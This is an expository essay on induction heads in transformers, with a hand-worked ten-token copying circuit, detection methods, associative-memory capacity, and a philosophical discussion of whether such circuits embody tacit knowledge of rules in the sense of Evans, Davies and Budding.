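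*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) uses an artificial task to test whether a model needs two layers to find a matching item and copy the one after it. One-layer models fail. In two-layer models, the heads in the first layer become previous-token heads and those in the second become induction heads.

### A pass by hand

The whole computation is small enough to do on paper if the vocabulary has only ten tokens: start, cat, sat, seven, red, blue, dog, on, the and ran. The token "start" opens every text. The text here is

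start red cat sat on cat

and the copying rule says that "sat" should come next.

Let each running vector have thirty slots in three groups of ten, with one slot per token in each group. The *current* slots record the token at this position, the *previous* slots record the token just before it, and the *next* slots hold the scores for the prediction. A token's embedding is one-hot, with a 1 in that token's current slot and 0 in the other twenty-nine. The matrix U extracts only the next slots.

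The previous-token head puts all its attention on the position just before. (At position 1 it can attend only to itself, so it marks "start" as its own predecessor, which does no harm here.) The head's output-value matrix moves the contents of the current slots into the previous slots. The running vector at position 4 then has a 1 in the current slot for "sat" and a 1 in the previous slot for "cat".

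The induction head's query-key matrix compares the current slots at its own position with the previous slots at every other position, and gives 5 points for a match:

sᵢⱼ = 5 × (current slots of xᵢ) · (previous slots of xⱼ)

At position 6 the current token is "cat", so a position scores 5 if its previous slots contain "cat" and 0 if they don't.

| Position | Current token | Marked as preceded by | Score from position 6 | Attention weight |
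|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | 0 | 0.0065 |
| 2 | red | start | 0 | 0.0065 |
| 3 | cat | red | 0 | 0.0065 |
| 4 | sat | cat | 5 | 0.9674 |
| 5 | on | sat | 0 | 0.0065 |
| 6 | cat | on | 0 | 0.0065 |

Since exp(5) is about 148.4 and exp(0) is 1, the formula gives position 4 a weight of 148.4 / (148.4 + 5), or 0.9674, and each of the other five positions a weight of 1 / 153.4. The earlier "cat" at position 3 gets only this smaller weight, even though it is the same token as the one at position 6.

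In this example's copying step, the output-value matrix multiplies the current slots by 10 and adds the results to the next slots. "Sat" scores 10 × 0.9674, or about 9.67. "Cat" appears at two positions with tiny weights and scores 0.13. "Start", "red" and "on" score 0.07 each, and the five tokens that don't occur in the text score 0. The model turns these scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula, and "sat" gets a probability of more than 99.9 per cent.

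Replacing "sat" with "seven" gives the text "start red cat seven on cat". The vector at position 4 now has a 1 in the current slot for "seven", but its previous slots still contain "cat", so the score from position 6 is still 5 and the attention weight is still 0.9674. The output-value matrix moves whatever is in the current slots, so "seven" now scores 9.67 and "sat" scores 0. If both occurrences of "cat" are then replaced with "dog", the 1 in the query and the 1 in the mark at position 4 both move from the "cat" slot to the "dog" slot, and their product doesn't change. Neither replacement requires altering any of the matrices. The same is true when any two different tokens A and B take the places of "cat" and "sat", as long as they don't occur elsewhere in the text.

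The toy circuit can also handle conflicting evidence. In "start cat sat cat seven cat", both "sat" and "seven" carry the mark "preceded by cat", so each gets a weight of about 0.493 and scores 4.93. If "sat" had followed "cat" twice and "seven" once, "sat" would have received about twice as much attention as "seven". Such a head in effect counts what came after A. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that exact counting is the limit the circuit approaches as the attention scores become very large. With 1 point for a match instead of 5, position 4 in the first text would get a weight of only 0.35, and the rest would go to tokens that never followed "cat". The paper treats this spreading of attention as useful because it resembles the smoothing that older statistical language models used to avoid relying too heavily on a few observations.

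### From slots to a trained network

A trained network's running vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, far fewer than three for every token in the vocabulary, so there is no room for separate slots. A group of slots corresponds instead to a subspace, a set of directions in which a head can write without much disturbing the others. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) finds such a subspace, which the output-value matrices of previous-token heads write into and the query-key matrices of induction heads read from. Removing this subspace from the attention calculation changed the model's accuracy drastically, as one would expect if it carries the marks.

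In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how closely trained heads follow the description. He replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the damage from disabling the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, a pattern that attended only to the previous token avoided 99 per cent of the damage. For the induction head, a pattern that attended to exact matches and to the first token of the text avoided about 65 per cent. Allowing for matches on two tokens in a row (A B C ... A B, then C) added another 10 percentage points. The simple account therefore describes the previous-token head almost perfectly, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution came from attention that even the extended account leaves out.

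Some models also get the same result in a different way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a mechanism they call pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In the text above, an earlier head at position 6 would attend to the other "cat" at position 3 and copy its *position*. The induction head would then shift this position forward by one and attend to position 4. Here the first head changes the query rather than the key, and no position needs to be marked "preceded by cat". This mechanism works only in models that store positions in the running vector, which the models of Elhage and colleagues did not do.

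### How researchers find induction heads

It is hard to tell what a head does from its matrices in a model with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token in an earlier repeat, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. They score heads on each property.

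The prefix-matching score uses a sequence of 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated four times. It is the average attention weight that the head gives to the positions where a perfect induction head would attend, so a perfect head scores 1. The copying score uses the change that the head's output makes to the score of every token in the sample, keeping only the increases relative to the average. It is the share of these increases that goes to the token the head attends to, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

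Heads' prefix-matching scores lie on a continuum, so any cut-off for induction heads is a convention. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that, on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times, about 3 per cent of the heads in Meta's open model Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and a few reach 0.98. *Copy-Paste Language Models* uses the same 0.3 cut-off to count induction heads.

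The 2024 paper uses only the prefix-matching score, on the grounds that many heads copy but few match. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training examples that helped form them, and finds that a probe based only on matching does this less well than one that covers the whole head. These results are compatible because a matching score is enough to identify the heads, but it measures only where a head attends, not what the head does with the token there.

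The eigenvalue test works directly on the matrices and needs no text. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the table of 2.5 billion entries, a positive eigenvalue means that attending to a certain mixture of tokens raises the scores of the same mixture. Elhage and colleagues therefore take positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying. The usual summary is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix. The table in the ten-token example has 10s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so all its eigenvalues are 10 and the ratio is 1.

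By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. None of them was an induction head, since the matching step needs more than one layer. To test for matching, one can apply the same method to the table that pairs each possible current token with each possible *preceding* token. Positive eigenvalues then mean that the head favours pairs in which the two tokens are the same. In the two-layer model, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both tests. Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, because they had first noticed these heads by their strong link with the previous-token head. They answered that a strong link could have had eigenvalues of either sign, and that seems right.

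The test can still mislead, as they acknowledge. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, attending to the first might change the two scores by −1 and −3, while attending to the second changes them by +2 and +4. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so this table also gets a perfect 1, even though attending to the first token lowers that token's own score. A good result therefore shows that a head copies on average over the vocabulary, not that it copies every token.

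### Later confirmations and corrections

The first correction concerned the original two-layer model, where Elhage and colleagues found that an error in their software had distorted the diagram of links between heads. The link with the previous-token head remained after the correction, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Previous-token heads still come before induction heads in newer designs. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model that computes its keys and values from a single compressed vector. All five induction heads it detects are in layer 12, with previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that disabling the previous-token heads reduces copying to near zero in three models, although those models already copied poorly on its test. The circuit isn't limited to written text. *In-Context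 Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) finds that matching heads in SpiritLM, a speech and text model, are distributed similarly for random speech tokens, random text tokens and a mixture of both.

The account of the matching step has needed more revision. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) show one way this happens. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model completed it with "Sally". To trace how, they split the running vectors into features, directions that tend to go with a recognisable property of the text.

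Both steps of the circuit were present. Some heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it produced a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and others carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". But the first set attended to "Aunt" mainly because it was a title before a first name, not simply because it was the previous token. The second set responded partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts instead. In a similar text about "Aunt Mary Sue", matching the token "Mary" and matching the aunt's name contributed independently to the attention score.

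So in ordinary prose, an exact match between tokens is only one of several things that direct the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues' examples don't show that nonsense text works in the same way, because they rely on meaningful content, such as a reference to an aunt, that a string of random tokens lacks. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) find separate heads for the two kinds of text. One kind of head copies token by token and is vital for copying nonsense, while the other copies whole words and is also used in translation.

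The copying step seems to change less than the matching step. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that induction heads in its early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One of these heads responds to rhyme. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later line in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. Its query-key matrix matches the vowel sound at the end of the line. Its output-value matrix then copies as in the toy example, promoting another line break.

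Even literal copying can be less clean than the toy example suggests. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies language models that fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Since the token at the position to be filled is hidden, it can't supply the query, so a first-layer head also has to bring in a neighbouring token to do that. The paper includes a table for one representative induction head, showing how attending to each token changes every token's score. On a sample of 26 tokens, the large entries lay along the diagonal, so attending to a token tended to raise that token's own score. Over the whole vocabulary, however, only about one in five tokens received the highest score when the head attended to them. The head may still raise the right token's score in most of the other cases, and other heads may raise it further, but the table is far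 from the uniform diagonal of the ten-token example.

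## Which rules the circuit mirrors

The matrices of the ten-token circuit treat all tokens alike, but one can also describe what the circuit does token by token or pair by pair. For a vocabulary of N tokens and texts in which A has occurred exactly once before, at least three theories predict the same copying.

The pair rules are the long list of separate instructions, with one axiom for each choice of A and B, which makes N² axioms.

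The token rules have a matching axiom and a copying axiom for each token, which makes 2N. Two of them are enough to predict "sat" after "cat sat ... cat":

1. If the current token is "cat", attend to the position after the earlier "cat".
2. If the attended position holds "sat", predict "sat".

The general rule is the copying rule itself, a single axiom that holds for any A and B.

| Theory | Axioms | For ten tokens | Used in each derivation | Pairs that each axiom covers |
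|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair rules | N² | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Token rules | 2N | 20 | 2 | N |
| General rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | N² |

### Where the comparison with Evans holds

With ten tokens, the first theory has a hundred axioms, like the list for Evans's language, and the second has twenty, like the smaller theory of that language. Each pair of tokens corresponds to one of his sentences, each matching axiom to a name, and each copying axiom to a predicate. The effects of losing an axiom also correspond. A circuit that lost its matching axiom for "cat" would stop copying after "cat", whatever came next, and one that lost its copying axiom for "sat" would stop copying "sat", whatever came before.

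One can also state the articulated theory of Evans's language with a twenty-first axiom, which combines names with predicates. Copying can have a similar axiom. Axiom 2 above connects "sat" with the prediction "sat" and makes this connection depend on where the head attends. A further axiom can cover that dependence by saying that the head applies the copying axiom of whatever token is at the attended position. All hundred derivations would then use this axiom. The obvious candidate for its cause is the way an attention head weights and adds what it reads, which is the same for all tokens. If a researcher reversed the sign of that addition, the head would lower the score of every token whose score it now raises. Likewise, a single change to a speaker's compositional state would turn all hundred of Evans's sentences into their denials.

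The comparison fails if one treats the general rule as the counterpart of the twenty-first axiom. That axiom, the compositional one, yields nothing without the other twenty, whereas the general rule replaces the individual copying axioms. It can replace them because they all have the same form, with the same token on both sides. No general rule could replace the twenty in Evans's language, because one can't work out what b denotes from the fact that a denotes John. Evans's language would allow such a rule only if every name denoted itself. The rule "for any name α, α denotes α" would then replace the ten axioms for names, and a speaker who knew it would understand an eleventh name on first hearing it.

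The general rule is more than an abbreviation of the twenty token rules because it also applies to new cases. Joining the token rules with "and" would also give a single axiom that requires a single state, but that axiom wouldn't apply to an eleventh token.

The general rule can also be split into two general axioms, one for matching and one for copying. A circuit might match by a general rule and copy by a list of token rules, or the reverse, so whether it mirrors token rules or a general rule has to be determined separately for each step.

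### What the number of weights excludes

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its running vectors have 768 numbers and its queries have 64. These figures give 50,257², or about 2.53 billion, pairs of tokens and 2 × 50,257, or 100,514, token rules. One attention head has four matrices of 768 × 64 numbers, for a total of 196,608 weights.

A head with one component for every pair would have to fit nearly 13,000 components into each weight. The rest of the network wouldn't help much. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the whole network has 117 million parameters, less than one for every twenty pairs.

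The head could not hold a true list, even in compressed form. Each entry in a true list could be present or absent regardless of the others, so recording 2.53 billion entries takes 2.53 billion bits. At 32 bits per weight, the head has about 6.3 million bits. It can produce the right answers for all the pairs only because the answers depend on one another.

The same argument doesn't rule out the token rules, because a record of which ones are present takes only 100,514 bits. The head has about two weights per rule, which is too few to store each rule separately, since two numbers can't specify a direction in 768 dimensions. However, the embedding table, which is outside the head, already describes the tokens with about 38.6 million numbers. The head only has to determine what happens to each token's vector, and many such instructions can overlap in the same weights.

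### Weights as a sum of token terms

A matrix can hold overlapping instructions if it is a sum of outer products. The outer product u vᵀ of two vectors u and v is a table with the product of u's a-th number and v's b-th number in row a and column b. Multiplying an input x by this table gives

(u vᵀ) x = (v · x) u

The output is u, scaled by how closely x resembles v. Adding many such tables gives a linear associative memory, in which each v is a cue that retrieves the corresponding u. If the cues are nearly perpendicular, each retrieves its own u with little interference from the rest. The idea goes back to neural network research in the early 1970s.

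Bietti and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, used it to explain how a simplified two-layer transformer acquires the copying circuit. They generated artificial text in which most tokens followed their predecessor with fixed probabilities that were the same in every text. The exceptions were the tokens that followed a few trigger tokens. Within one text, a trigger was always followed by the same token, but that token changed from text to text, so the model could predict it only by copying. The model learned the fixed probabilities quickly and the copying more slowly.

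In their construction, the weights of the induction head are sums of outer products. Let eₖ be the embedding of token k, uₖ the output vector that promotes k, and M the previous-token head's output-value matrix, so that M eₖ is the mark "preceded by k". Leaving out details of how the head stores its values, the two matrices are

matching: Σₖ eₖ (M eₖ)ᵀ, with one term for each trigger k

copying: Σₖ uₖ eₖᵀ, with one term for each token k

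If the current token is "cat", the term for "cat" gives a high score to any position marked "preceded by cat", and the other terms contribute almost nothing. If every token can be a trigger, there are N matching terms and N copying terms. The terms correspond one to one with the token rules, so the theory that states those rules is a serious hypothesis about the weights and not just a bookkeeping device.

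The way training works also gives a reason to expect such sums. When the head attends to "sat" and should have promoted it more strongly, a training step adds a small multiple of the outer product for "sat" to the copying matrix. In their theoretical analysis, Bietti and colleagues train each matrix with a single step, starting with the copying matrix, then the matching matrix, and then the matrix that directs the previous-token head.

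The previous-token head may also contain a list, as Wang and Sato (2024) found in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* when they changed how the model represents position. Bietti and colleagues gave each absolute position its own vector, so the head's attention matrix became a sum over positions, with one term connecting position 6 to position 5, another connecting 7 to 6, and so on. These learned connections get weaker later in the text. Wang and Sato used relative positions, such as "one back". The matrix then has a term for each token, equally strong at every position, but the mechanism fails to activate for tokens outside the training distribution. A full list of token rules for their model would therefore have 3N axioms, the last N for marking what came before. In Bietti and colleagues' model, the list for this step has an axiom for each position and none for any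 token.

### How many terms fit

In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) later determined how many associations one matrix can hold. They require each of n cues to give its own target a higher score than any of the other n − 1 targets. For independent random vectors of d numbers, they prove that, in the limit of large n and d, some d × d matrix can do this if d² is greater than about 2n ln n, and none can if d² is smaller. For GPT-2 small, where d is 768, the formula allows about 28,700 associations. A correction for finite sizes, which they conjecture, would raise this to about 41,600. Both figures are below the 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

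A single head can store fewer associations than this, because its queries have only 64 numbers. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, calculate the capacity of matrices with such a bottleneck. For GPT-2's dimensions, their formula gives about 18,600 associations when the bottleneck is a quarter as wide as the running vector, and a head's bottleneck is only a twelfth as wide as that vector. They prove the upper limit for a simplified problem, where each cue has its own set of rival targets, but their simulations of the original problem agree with it. They find that networks of moderate size store more than the formula predicts, so these numbers are rough.

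The limits apply to *arbitrary* associations between random vectors, such as cities with their countries, so they don't rule out a head that copies the whole vocabulary. Copying associates each token with itself, and many models use the same vectors for input and output, so that uₖ is eₖ. In those models, the head can use the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. With 50,257 random vectors of length 1 in 768 dimensions, each token then scores 1 for itself, and the next-highest token scores only about 0.17. A head's bottleneck narrows this margin, but the limit for arbitrary associations still doesn't apply.

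Trained embeddings aren't random either. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) considers models that can also learn their embeddings, which lets training arrange the vectors to suit the memory. Capacity therefore counts against one kind of token theory, the kind that gives every token its own unrelated instruction. If a head copies more tokens than it could store as an arbitrary list, it must be using something the tokens have in common.

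### The identity and the sum in small matrices

Suppose that running vectors have three numbers and that input and output vectors are the same. Let "cat" be (1, 0, 0), "sat" (0, 1, 0) and "dog" (0, 0, 1). Training on "cat" and "sat" alone produces the sum of two terms:

```
( 1 0 0 )   ( 0 0 0 )   ( 1 0 0 )
( 0 0 0 ) + ( 0 1 0 ) = ( 0 1 0 )
( 0 0 0 )   ( 0 0 0 )   ( 0 0 0 )
```

A third term for "dog" would put a 1 in the last diagonal entry, making the sum equal to the identity matrix. Because the sum of token terms and the identity would then be the same matrix, we couldn't ask which of the two a head has.

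Without the third term, they differ for some tokens left out of training. Let "seven" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "red" be (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| Token attended to | In training? | Output of the two-term sum | Token it promotes most | Token the identity promotes most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | yes | (1, 0, 0) | cat | cat |
| sat | yes | (0, 1, 0) | sat | sat |
| dog | no | (0, 0, 0) | none | dog |
| seven | no | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | seven | seven |
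| red | no | (0.6, 0, 0) | cat | red |

The sum has no term for "seven" but still copies it perfectly, because the vector for "seven" is a mixture of the vectors for "cat" and "sat", and the terms for those two tokens together return it unchanged. The vector for "dog" is perpendicular to both, so the sum maps it to zero. The vector for "red" lies partly in the trained directions, and the sum returns only that part, which is closer to the vector for "cat" than to the vector for "red".

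The two-term sum therefore acts as the identity on the subspace that the trained tokens' vectors span, and fails only outside it. Training on a new token matters if its vector lies outside the span of the earlier tokens' vectors.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove a result about the unfavourable case for the simplest copying task, where the input is a single token and the correct output is the same token. They train a layer of attention heads on some tokens and test it on one that never occurred in training. Early in training, the changes to the output-value matrix lie roughly in the span of the trained tokens' terms. As the embedding dimension grows, the new token's vector becomes almost perpendicular to those of the trained tokens, so training at first does not help the layer copy the new token. The proof covers only the start of training, but in their experiments the failure also gets worse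 as the embedding dimension grows.

Their remedy is to add b times the identity to each head's output-value matrix, where b is a single number that the model learns. Every training example that calls for copying now pushes b up, whatever its token, and a larger b strengthens copying for every token, including new ones, so b is as close to a general rule as a weight can be. They also add a learned multiple of the identity to each head's query-key matrix. With both changes, GPT-2 has 288 extra parameters, two for each head, and predicts Wikipedia text slightly better. Some heads in the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 already have matrices with unusually strong diagonals, which resemble the added identity.

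GPT-2 itself is closer to the favourable case, as it has 65 times as many tokens as dimensions. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the tokens have random vectors of length 1, the same for input and output, and that each has an equal term in the sum. The term for "cat" contributes 1 to the score of "cat" when the head attends to it. Each other term contributes the square of its token's dot product with "cat", which is 1/768 on average. There are 50,256 other terms, so together they contribute about 65. If training had left "cat" out, its score would fall from about 66 to about 65, a loss of 1.5 per cent. (A head with a bottleneck of 64 would lose even less.)

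If the output vectors are instead unrelated to the input vectors, the contributions of the other terms are as often negative as positive and average out to zero. A token without its own term would then score about 0 rather than 1. Both matrices are sums with one term for every token, but only the first copies new tokens, and it does so nearly as well as it copies old ones.

The same reasoning applies to matching. If every token is a trigger, the matching matrix of Bietti and colleagues equals (Σₖ eₖ eₖᵀ) Mᵀ, and the sum in brackets is close to a multiple of the identity when there are many random tokens. The matrix is then close to a multiple of Mᵀ, which compares the current token with the mark at each position and doesn't single out any token.

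Real embeddings are less evenly spread than random ones, and the terms for different tokens aren't equal. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) summarises earlier work by Cabannes and others, in which token frequency and correlations between embeddings affect how quickly a memory learns and how much its associations interfere. A head trained on ordinary text may therefore copy well in the directions that common tokens occupy and poorly elsewhere. The general rule would then hold of the head only within a subspace, and it would matter how large that subspace is.

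### One state or many

Suppose that a head's copying matrix is a sum of 50,257 token terms. Does the head have 50,257 states, or one?

The case for many states rests on Davies's revision test. Adding (u_on − u_sat) e_satᵀ to the copying matrix of the ten-token example makes the head promote "on" whenever it attends to "sat", whatever token came before. It still copies the other nine tokens as it did. This one change affects all ten pairs that end in "sat" and no others, as revising a copying axiom for "sat" should. The terms can count as separate states even though they share weights, because Davies's definition requires states that explain ranges of transitions but doesn't require them to be in different places.

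A weakness of this argument is that a researcher can make the same change to any matrix, even one that never had separate terms. If the identity matrix copies "sat" and the researcher adds a correction for "sat" alone, the result is a general rule with an exception. That doesn't show that there was a separate rule for "sat" before the correction.

The best argument for a single state is that the division into token terms may not be a fact about the matrix at all. In two dimensions, the outer products for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the identity. So do those for (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6):

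```
( 0.36 0.48 )   (  0.64 -0.48 )   ( 1 0 )
( 0.48 0.64 ) + ( -0.48  0.36 ) = ( 0 1 )
```

Any other pair of perpendicular vectors of length 1 would work equally well. Even if training built the matrix from "cat" and "sat", nothing in the finished matrix favours that division over the others. The mirror constraint concerns what a state causes now, not how it came about.

The defender of many states can answer that the embeddings favour one division, since the inputs to the head are tokens and not arbitrary vectors. This is a good answer for the ten-token circuit, where each token has its own slot. The diagonal entry for "cat" does all the copying of "cat" and copies nothing else. By the mirror constraint, then, the hand-built circuit has token rules, although its uniform diagonal looks like the purest example of a general rule. The answer is much weaker for 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions.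 At most 768 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that space, so the terms have to overlap. Overlap can also be useful. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) notes that random embeddings, which overlap, let a model store more facts than strictly perpendicular ones do.

In Davies's formulation of the constraint, as *Interpreting Images* presents it, if the axioms behind some cases also entail a further case, the states that explain the first cases must jointly suffice to explain the further one. The token rules that yield "cat sat" and "dog seven" also yield "cat seven" and "dog sat", so the states behind the first two should suffice for the other two. But in the three-number example, the states that copy "cat" and "sat" also copy an untrained "seven", even though the token rules for "cat" and "sat" entail nothing about "seven". Copying these words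 therefore has a common cause in the system but no common axiom in the token theory. The mirror constraint also requires shared axioms for shared causes, so the token theory fails.

Whether the head has one state or many seems to depend on how much of a token's copying comes from its own term in the sum, and not on the number of terms by itself. If nearly all of the copying comes from that term, the head has many states, no matter how much they share weights. If nearly all of it comes from other tokens' terms, as in the calculation for random vectors, the head has one state that happened to develop token by token. There is no sharp line between these cases, and a trained network probably won't always fall clearly on one side.

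Terms that are hard to separate also don't show that a matrix encodes a general rule. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrix for arbitrary associations isn't the plain sum of outer products. Training adjusts the whole matrix until each correct target scores just above its strongest rival, so a change meant for one association could easily upset others. The matrix still stores only a list of associations, and it wouldn't give the right answer for one that wasn't in its training data.

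### A rule with one exception

A sceptic can propose a deviant rule, such as copying every token except "dog" and predicting "cat" when the head attends to "dog". If the model copies "dog", that rule is false. But the sceptic can choose an exception that nobody has tried. Testing all 50,257 tokens wouldn't prevent this, because the exception could be "dog" after "seven" at position 412. Some deviant rule will always fit every output so far.

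The deviant rule isn't wrong because it is longer. One could invent a word for "copies, except in the case of dog" and state the rule as briefly as the ordinary one. It is wrong if nothing inside the circuit corresponds to the exception. With the three-number vectors, a head that follows the deviant rule has this matrix:

```
( 1 0 1 )
( 0 1 0 )
( 0 0 0 )
```

The last column sends "dog" to "cat". In a head with the identity matrix, the last column differs from the others only in the position of its 1. A researcher could tell the two heads apart from their weights without running them on "dog". The deviant rule also has a different causal structure. A researcher should be able to remove its exception without changing the rest of the copying, while the identity matrix has no exception to remove.

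The absence of a term for a token isn't enough to make a deviant rule true, either. The two-term sum has no term for "seven" but still copies it, so "copies everything except seven" would be false of that head, even though training never included "seven". The same head fails to copy "dog", but no component blocks "dog", so the plain description is that the head copies the tokens in a certain subspace.

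The restricted rule, "copy after these few tokens", sometimes describes a head better than the general rule does. In one version of Bietti and colleagues' experiment, the triggers were the same tokens in every text. The induction head then attended mainly to tokens that followed those triggers, and its matching matrix needed terms only for those triggers. When the triggers varied at random from text to text, the head became active for any repeated token. The two heads had the same design but differed in what their training rewarded.

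A circuit could also mirror a mix of general and particular rules. To prove that a matrix can reach the limit on capacity, Barnfield and colleagues construct one that stores most associations in a large common block and uses a small reserve block to correct those that come out wrong. They weren't describing a trained network, but a copying head built this way might have the identity in its main part and a short list of exceptions beside it. The correct theory of that head would then have a general axiom and a few particular ones.

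The hardest case is a model that fails to copy some token for reasons outside the copying circuit. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen to tokens that never occur in training. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The training examples push the output vectors of tokens that do occur apart again. Lazić and colleagues prove that once the model gives two unseen tokens a low enough probability, each step brings their output vectors closer together. The vectors end up nearly identical. Lazić and colleagues found signs of this in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens reserved for later use.

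If such a model has a head with a perfect identity matrix, the head returns an unused token's vector unchanged when it attends to that token. But the scores of all the unused tokens go up together, so the model can't reliably produce the right one. "Copies every token except the unused ones" is then true of the model's behaviour but false of the head, which copies these vectors just as it copies the vector for "cat". This fits Lazić and colleagues' finding that adding the identity isn't enough when a problem contains several unseen symbols, and that the embeddings also have to be kept apart.

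## Whether the inputs share the structure that tacit knowledge requires

One mechanism can serve all the cases under a rule only if a feature they share activates it. Syst's device for initial b can serve "bat", "big" and the rest because they all begin with that letter. In *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989) and *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990), Davies argued that the input states of many neural networks have no such shared feature, and that these networks therefore lack tacit knowledge in the strict sense.

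### Davies's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system tacitly knows a rule only if its processing is causally systematic relative to the pattern that the rule describes. In a passage that Budding quotes, Davies asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor".
2. Processing is causally systematic only if the input states that show the pattern share a syntactic property, which is a physical property that goes with their meaning and fixes what they cause.
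3. In a network with distributed representations, input states with the same meaning don't share such a property, because the pattern of activity that stands for a thing changes with the context.
4. Such a network is therefore not strictly causally systematic, and the claim that it tacitly knows a rule is at best approximately correct.

The second premise is needed because no mechanism can respond to a meaning directly. A ticket machine accepts a two-pound coin because of the coin's size, weight and metal, and it gives the right ticket only because these properties correlate with the coin's value. If coins of the same value had nothing physical in common, the machine would need a separate detector for each coin. The premise would be trivial if *any* property counted, since all the inputs that a mechanism treats alike share the property of being treated alike. Davies's definition may be too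 weak to exclude that property.

Davies's objection doesn't apply to every network. Suppose a network receives the three-letter strings through fifteen input units, one for each letter in each place, connected directly to the outputs. The unit for initial b is active only for the twenty-five strings that begin with b, and its connections contribute the sound of b to each pronunciation. This network tacitly knows the rule for initial b just as Syst does.

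Now suppose that initial b activates one set of units when the second letter is a, a partly different set when it is i, and so on for each of the five possible second letters. The connections that produce the first sound of "bat" then differ somewhat from those that produce the first sound of "big". The network may still pronounce all 125 strings correctly, but if a teacher corrected its "bat", the correction would carry over to "big" only as far as the two sets of units overlap. Davies would call the rule approximately true of such a network.

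### Coffee and the dimension shift

The third premise comes from a view of networks that Smolensky (1988) defended in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* as an alternative to the classical view of the mind. On this view, the numbers in a network stand for features much finer than the concepts people consciously use. A pattern over many units, rather than any single unit, stands for coffee, and the laws that govern the network apply to the units. The dimension shift is the change from describing a system by its concepts to describing it by its units.

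Smolensky illustrates how a network might represent coffee by taking the pattern for a cup with coffee in it and subtracting the pattern for an empty cup. The remaining features might be a hot brown liquid, a burnt smell, and a liquid touching porcelain. But doing the same with a tin of coffee would leave dry brown grains, a burnt smell, and something touching metal, while a coffee bush would leave red berries and no burnt smell. These remainders have a family resemblance, but no single feature is common to all of them. A mechanism that responded to hot brown liquid would miss the tin and the bush, and would also respond to things that aren't coffee, such as gravy.

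In Budding's verbal version of the argument, "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" contain the same word but produce different patterns in the network. If no pattern is common to all inputs about coffee, different inputs may engage different causes. The argument applies even if the network makes no mistakes.

### Budding's weaker condition

Budding grants that representations in a transformer vary with context, but rejects the second premise. She keeps two of Davies's conditions unchanged: semantic description, which requires that input and output states stand for something, and causal systematicity. Her example is a network that completes prompts about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It meets the first condition because its inputs and outputs are words, which have conventional meanings. To be causally systematic, it would need to use one process for all prompts about the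 Eiffel Tower and another for all those about the Brandenburg Gate. Like Davies, she doesn't require that these processes themselves have a meaning anyone could state.

Davies's remaining condition would require a unit or pattern that is active for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Budding instead requires only that the model map inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space. She thinks the embedding layer does this, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and she calls the layer "a kind of *semantic categorizer*". She defends the change by arguing that Davies's condition was meant to ensure that all inputs of one kind reach the same mechanism. If nearness ensures this, the inputs don't need to share anything strictly identical.

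This has some merit, because a layer of a network usually turns small differences between inputs into small differences between outputs, so nearby inputs tend to get similar treatment. Similar treatment could still have separate causes, but she keeps causal systematicity as a further condition, which rules out that case.

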